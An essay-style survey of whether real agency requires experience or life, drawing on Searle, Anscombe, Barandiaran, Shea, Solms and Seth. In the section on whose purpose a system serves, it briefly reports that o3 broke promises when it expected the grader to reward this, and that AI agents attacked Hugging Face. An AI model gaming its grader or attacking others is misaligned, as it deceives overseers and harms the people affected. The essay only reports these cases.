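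In these studies, the people who carried out longer plans were all conscious of them. TN knew he was walking down a corridor, and GY understood and remembered his instructions. The rats used knowledge about an absent food, but nobody has shown that rats feel nothing. Companies can plan for decades, but they have conscious members. So none of these cases is known to involve an organism that plans far ahead without any experience. This isn't evidence that such planning is impossible, because researchers have no unconscious people to test.

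A more demanding experiment would combine blindsight with devaluation. A patient would learn to earn two rewards by responding to stimuli he denied seeing, and the experimenters would then make one reward unattractive. If he stopped working for that reward but not the other, with no new feedback, he would be using information he was unaware of to pursue goals flexibly, although he would still be conscious and know what he wanted.

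## What are the arguments that real agency does require experience or life?

The people in these experiments all had experiences and knew roughly what they were trying to do. Some philosophers think a real agent needs both experience and such knowledge. Others think it has to be alive. Most of these philosophers could accept that a chess program is an agent in the goal sense, but they deny that its goals are really its own.

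### Borrowed goals

We can read the two-door machine as seeking the prize or as avoiding it. A woman playing the same game seems different, because she wants the prize and would want it even if nobody ever interpreted her. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think her experience explains this difference.

"Intentionality" here means aboutness, as when a belief is about snow or a desire is about a prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the theory of phenomenal intentionality holds that some mental states are about things simply because of what they are like to have, and that all other aboutness derives at least partly from theirs. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue for this with examples such as seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like the colour of an object at a certain place in a room, and it is hard to see how anyone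 could have exactly that experience without representing a pen in a room. A road sign, by contrast, is about a town only because people use it that way. If a chess program's goal is about winning only because people interpret it that way, the program does not really want to win.

Searle's argument in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) starts from the fact that mental states represent things under some aspects and not others. For example, a man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. His behaviour doesn't show which he wants, because he would walk to the same tap either way, and Searle thought that facts about the man's brain cells wouldn't settle it either. On his view, it is a desire for water because of how things seem to the man. Searle concluded that an unconscious state can be about something only if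 it could in principle become conscious, as a sleeping person's belief about Paris could. He called this the Connection Principle. If it is true, processes that nobody could become conscious of, such as the early stages of vision, aren't really about anything. They are brain mechanisms that we describe as if they followed rules, and the chess program's search would likewise be a mechanism that isn't really about anything.

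The philosopher Uriah Kriegel finds two claims in Searle's work. The first is that only a being that could have conscious intentional states can have any intentional states. The second is that every unconscious intentional state could itself become conscious. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls phenomenal intentionality a nonstarter as a general account, because much intentionality is unconscious. This is a good objection to the second claim. But the clearest examples of unconscious beliefs and desires come from people, who are conscious, so they don't count against the first. If the first claim is true, a chess program that could never have experiences has no intentional states.

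A better reply is that a system can represent things under aspects without any experience. Suppose a shop's software holds two records for one customer, one under her maiden name and one under her married name. It sends a birthday voucher addressed to the first name and a final demand addressed to the second. To explain this, we have to distinguish two ways the software represents the same woman. Conceptual role theories explain a state's content similarly, by how the state relates to other states.

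Searle would answer that the records are about a customer only to the staff. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese. His answers convince the people outside, but he understands none of them, and Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that we wouldn't expect a single brain cell to understand Chinese either.

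Other theories explain where aboutness comes from without appealing to experience or users. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe a classical version based on functions, which defines a trait's function by the effects it had during natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so pumping is its function. Likewise, if a training process kept the versions of the two-door machine that found the prize and discarded the rest, the machine's function is to find the prize. Its history then favours that reading, even though both readings fit its behaviour. History can't settle every case. If a mouse's ancestors survived by finding cheddar, they also survived by finding cheese, so their history doesn't determine which of the two the mouse's goal is. Experience may not settle this either, because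 a woman who enjoys a piece of cheddar can't always tell whether any other cheese would have satisfied her.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A person's knowledge of his own action is like the shopping list, because it guides what he does instead of reporting it.

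Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, follow the philosopher John Schwenkler in setting three conditions for intentional action. People must know that they are acting intentionally, know it without observation, and need no observation to explain why. Someone sketching a robot doesn't watch his hand to find out what he is drawing. A thermostat fails all three conditions, and so does a simple chess program, which has no representation of itself as playing.

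Davidson thought that even requiring an agent to know what he is doing was too strong. He imagined a man who presses hard on a page, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is doing it intentionally. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man at least knows that he is writing and why he is pressing so hard. Requiring only that much knowledge still excludes the thermostat.

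None of the conditions requires the knowledge to be felt. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces Anscombe's idea to Wittgenstein's case of knowing how one's own limbs are arranged. Anscombe held that people can say their leg is bent without inferring it from a sensation such as a tingle in the knee. If knowledge of one's own actions is similar, it does not rest on a special sensation, although a being with no sensations at all might be unable to have it.

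Suppose the delivery robot can answer questions. When asked why it is heading for the ferry, it answers from the plan that is steering it, without consulting its camera. If the camera shows that it has taken a wrong turning, it corrects its route and keeps the plan, just as the shopper would put back the margarine. The robot therefore has at least the functional part of what Anscombe described, which is close to access consciousness in Block's sense. A language model that explains its own actions may not have even that, because it could be producing the explanation by rereading the transcript, as the detective would. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the explanation comes from whatever caused the action.

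Zhang and Varshney think an AI system can only simulate giving reasons, because people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them. A sailor who hauls on a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan, but he still acts intentionally because he can defer to someone who does. In their view, nobody can defer to an AI tool in this way, because it has no understanding. This argument assumes that AI lacks consciousness and understanding, so it can't show that agency requires them. Their main worry is about people, who may lose track of their own reasons when a tool makes choices for them.

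The argument about other people also proves less than it seems, because a castaway who builds a raft acts for reasons even though nobody is there to question her. She presumably learned to give reasons from other people, but a language model learned from other people too. Anscombe's objection does support a distinction between agents that can give reasons for what they are doing and agents that only pursue goals, whether or not giving reasons requires experience.

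### Having something to lose

Some critics require life instead of self-knowledge. Barandiaran's 2009 account of minimal agency, written with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, sets three conditions:

- Individuality: it distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is an active source of its interaction with those surroundings, not just something they push around.
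- Normativity: it regulates the interaction by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

A bacterium builds its membrane out of what it takes in, swims under its own power and dies if it can't find food. Food is therefore good for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. A thermostat isn't damaged when it lets the room go cold. A language model's answers don't build or repair the network that produces them, and a bad answer doesn't damage the network.

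The POMDP model leaves all this out. It takes an objective as given and computes how to pursue it. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, Frank (2026) helps to explain what is missing by using the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's distinction between a logic of control and a logic of autonomy. The logic of control is that of an engineer who studies a system from outside to find out what its parts are and how they interact. Frank counts every living thing as an autonomous agent, because it maintains itself, makes its own goals and acts on its own behalf.

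Someone who thinks agency doesn't require experience could accept all of this, since none of the three conditions mentions experience. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also connect agency with self-maintenance and describe bacteria as behaving purposefully without conscious awareness. They leave open whether future machines could do the same. Requiring life for agency would mean requiring experience only if every living thing felt something.

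Formosa and colleagues are stricter about existing AI systems, which they describe as confined to pre-programmed objectives and unable to adapt to new contexts. The claim about adaptation is now hard to defend, given the long programming tasks that AI agents complete. The objection about objectives also applies to bacteria, since *E. coli* got its attraction to sugar from evolution and did not choose it. If the goal is still the bacterium's own, this must be because of what sugar does for the bacterium.

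Self-maintenance also fits some human goals badly. A hunger striker damages her own body in pursuit of her goal, yet she seems at least as much of an agent as someone eating lunch. Defenders can reply that people take part in ways of life with their own norms, which can conflict with the body's needs. But if a political cause can give rise to norms, it is less clear why a machine would need a metabolism to have them.

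### Whose purpose is it?

According to *Machine Intentions*, sceptics commonly assume that a machine can't act of its own accord because its design specification completely determines its purpose. This is plausible for a clock but not for systems that learn. For example, nobody specified that OpenAI's o3 should break its promises when it believed the grader would reward that. Popa argues more cautiously, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that AI systems can identify and pursue goals but can't be morally responsible for what they do, because they rely on human goals and values built into their design.

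In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) thinks that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these are externally imposed, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. On this view, an AI agent doesn't gain a purpose of its own just by pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that the agents behind it had purposes of their own.

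His criterion concerns where purposes come from. He argues that in nature they arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour. A bacterium may be an example. It swims towards sugar, which keeps it alive to swim towards more, so what its behaviour achieves helps to explain why it still exists. The delivery robot, by contrast, makes deliveries that help its owner, and it stays in service only because the owner wants more of them. It charges its own battery, but for the sake of the deliveries.

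This criterion doesn't refer to experience, and Shea says it isn't "organocentric" either. AI systems could develop purposes of their own, and he sees tiny hints of this already. For example, delivery robots might spend their fees on electricity and spare parts, and use any money left over to build copies of themselves. Designs that earned more would spread. After enough generations, the deliveries would explain why the robots existed, much as sugar explains why the bacterium does, and the robots might still feel nothing. Shea points out that people could choose instead to make AI more powerful while keeping it a tool.

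Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, identical to a natural one. It would have no purposes if an organism's purposes come from a history of natural selection, but it would have them from the start, despite being designed, if they come from the way the organism keeps itself going. It seems odd to deny it purposes, since it would starve just as a natural bacterium would. But rejecting the historical account for this reason also means losing the easiest way to show that the two-door machine seeks the prize.

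Some biologists distrust the idea of natural purposes. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argues that neither concept belongs in modern evolutionary biology. Shea could agree that natural selection explains how bacteria came to swim towards sugar, and say that having a purpose consists in facts of this kind. The criticism is more damaging to anyone who thinks purpose is something extra that organisms have and machines lack.

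### What feeling might do

Several scientific theories give consciousness a function, and some imply that a very flexible agent would be hard to build without it. The central exchange in global workspace theory, for example, would help the delivery robot combine information about a closed bridge, a low battery and a ferry timetable into a new plan. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), longtime defenders of the theory, commented on an Anthropic study of the inner workings of a language model. They concluded that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but urged caution because of its different anatomy and sense of self and its lack of a body and a lasting memory of events.

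Researchers have tested the theory against integrated information theory, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American that the evidence partly conflicted and did not settle which theory was right. The outcome matters for AI because, of the two, only integrated information theory rules out consciousness in conventional chips.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness in animals. An animal with this ability can learn the value of new combinations of features, such as a particular colour together with a particular smell. It can also build on what it has learned, and revise it when values change. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this kind of learning requires a set of capacities, including binding features together and keeping them in mind for a while, and that an animal with the whole set has at least minimal experience.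 The rats that worked less for a food that had made them ill showed part of this flexibility. The marker may not work for machines, because engineers can write a program that learns in these ways without giving it the rest of the capacities.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, start from feelings such as hunger and suffocation. In familiar conditions, reflexes meet the body's needs. An overheated mammal, for example, pants without deciding to. In a burning building, ordinary breathing stops working, but an animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether each thing it tries makes matters better or worse, and can change course before it dies.

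They add that feelings must differ in quality, because meeting one need doesn't make up for neglecting another. Suppose an animal's overheating and suffocation are both at 8 out of 10. If it tracked only the total, 16 out of 20, it could halve that total by cooling down completely, and then suffocate. An animal also has to decide which need to deal with now. A lecturer, for example, usually notices a full bladder only at the end of the lecture, when they can do something about it.

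Solms and colleagues are building a simulated agent on these principles. It has three competing needs and only limited sensors for its body and surroundings, so it must estimate which need is most pressing and how confident to be in each plan. They predict that it would pass a version of a test that zebrafish pass. Zebrafish given a drug such as cocaine in a certain place come to prefer that place, although the drug meets no nutritional need. The agent should likewise be drawn to signals that used to accompany something it needed but no longer do. Solms and colleagues admit that a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings could also pass, so they base their case on the agent's mechanism rather than its behaviour.

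But parts of that mechanism are common. Every POMDP agent estimates states it can't observe directly, and the delivery robot might learn its battery level from a gauge that is sometimes wrong. An agent can also keep its needs separate without feeling them, for example with a utility function that is 0 whenever any one need goes unmet. Solms and colleagues' own agent ultimately chooses between plans using a single number, expected free energy, which it calculates from a model that keeps the needs distinct. They call its states subjective because they are good or bad from the agent's own point of view and only the agent has access to them. In that limited sense, the robot's estimate of its battery level is subjective too. So either many simple robots feel something, or experience requires more than this kind of subjectivity.

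In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as linking emotion, mood and the basic feeling of being alive to the predictions the brain uses to regulate the body. According to Solms and colleagues, Seth concedes that robots with real energy needs could regulate themselves in a non-biological way, and might then be artificially alive and conscious. Solms and colleagues' present agent probably would not qualify, because its body is simulated and nothing physical breaks down when it starves.

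*Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot* (The Good Determinist, 2026) recommends not giving machines the capacities that seem to bring consciousness in animals, because the machines might suffer if such theories are right.

### Can a function be evidence of experience?

Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. They want researchers to assume by default that such AI is not conscious. They distinguish sharply between intelligence and consciousness, challenge the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

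The neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects to the sharp distinction between intelligence and consciousness. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) quotes the *Nature* article as counting "doing, or performing functions" as intelligence. Any ability researchers could measure in an AI system then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles consciousness in people. Fleming complains that this rules out AI consciousness by argument and leaves nothing for experiments to test.

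Scientists compare conscious with unconscious processing in people, as in studies of blindsight, and ask which functions go with the conscious kind. Fleming's examples are global availability, metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes) and agency. We wouldn't ordinarily call these intelligence, since a calculator can solve a hard problem without estimating how likely its answer is to be right. "Agency" in this research presumably means something like voluntary control, so its link to consciousness doesn't imply that a thermostat is slightly conscious.

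Fleming is right that nobody can settle the question by choosing a broad definition of intelligence, but the other two arguments in the *Nature* article don't depend on that definition. A defender of the article could also accept that metacognition goes with experience in people and still doubt that it does in machines. Block's superblindsighter was meant to show that a function might occur without the experience that usually accompanies it. In human studies, researchers compare functions with reports from people they already take to be conscious. They can't rely on a language model's reports in the same way, because the model learned to talk about experience from human writing.

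In a separate commentary on Seth's work, Fleming and Shea argue that it is arbitrary to suspect that unknown biological details matter only for consciousness, since they might also matter for goal-directed planning or imagination. But AI systems already plan on ordinary chips, which is good evidence that planning doesn't need those details. Nobody has comparable evidence about experience, so there is some reason to treat the two differently. Fleming also doubts that moral status has to depend on consciousness. It might instead depend on biological features such as frailty and the constant need to maintain a body, which would give life a special importance even if agency did not require life.

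### Definition, possibility and actual cases

Some of these objections are about what the word "agent" should mean, others about whether an agent could lack experience, and others about whether particular systems are agents or feel anything.

| View | Is the goal sense enough for real agency? | Could a real agent lack experience? | What about current AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No, real goals require aboutness | Only if it could have experiences | Its goals are only attributed |
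| Anscombe | No, the agent must know what it is doing | Left open | Depends on where its explanations come from |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No, the agent must maintain itself by its own norms | Yes, if some living things feel nothing | Not an agent |
| Shea | Not for purposes of one's own | Nothing in the criterion rules it out | Acts for imposed purposes |
| Functional theories of consciousness | They need not object | Perhaps only if it is fairly inflexible | May have some of the relevant functions |

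Phenomenal intentionality supports the claim that agency requires experience less clearly than Searle's version suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its general claims cover only actual intentional states, not all possible ones. A defender can therefore hold that every actual belief and desire depends on experience, while allowing that some possible ones don't. On Kriegel's version, an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about, and the experience that matters is the interpreter's. This seems to allow a chess program without experience to want to win, if an ideal interpreter would read it that way.

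Seth, Block and Tononi aren't in the table because their article is about consciousness, not about what agency requires. If they are right, or if integrated information theory is, AI agents are good examples of agency without experience. The functional theories weaken those examples, because on these theories, the more flexibly an agent copes with a closed bridge, the more reason there may be to think that it feels something.
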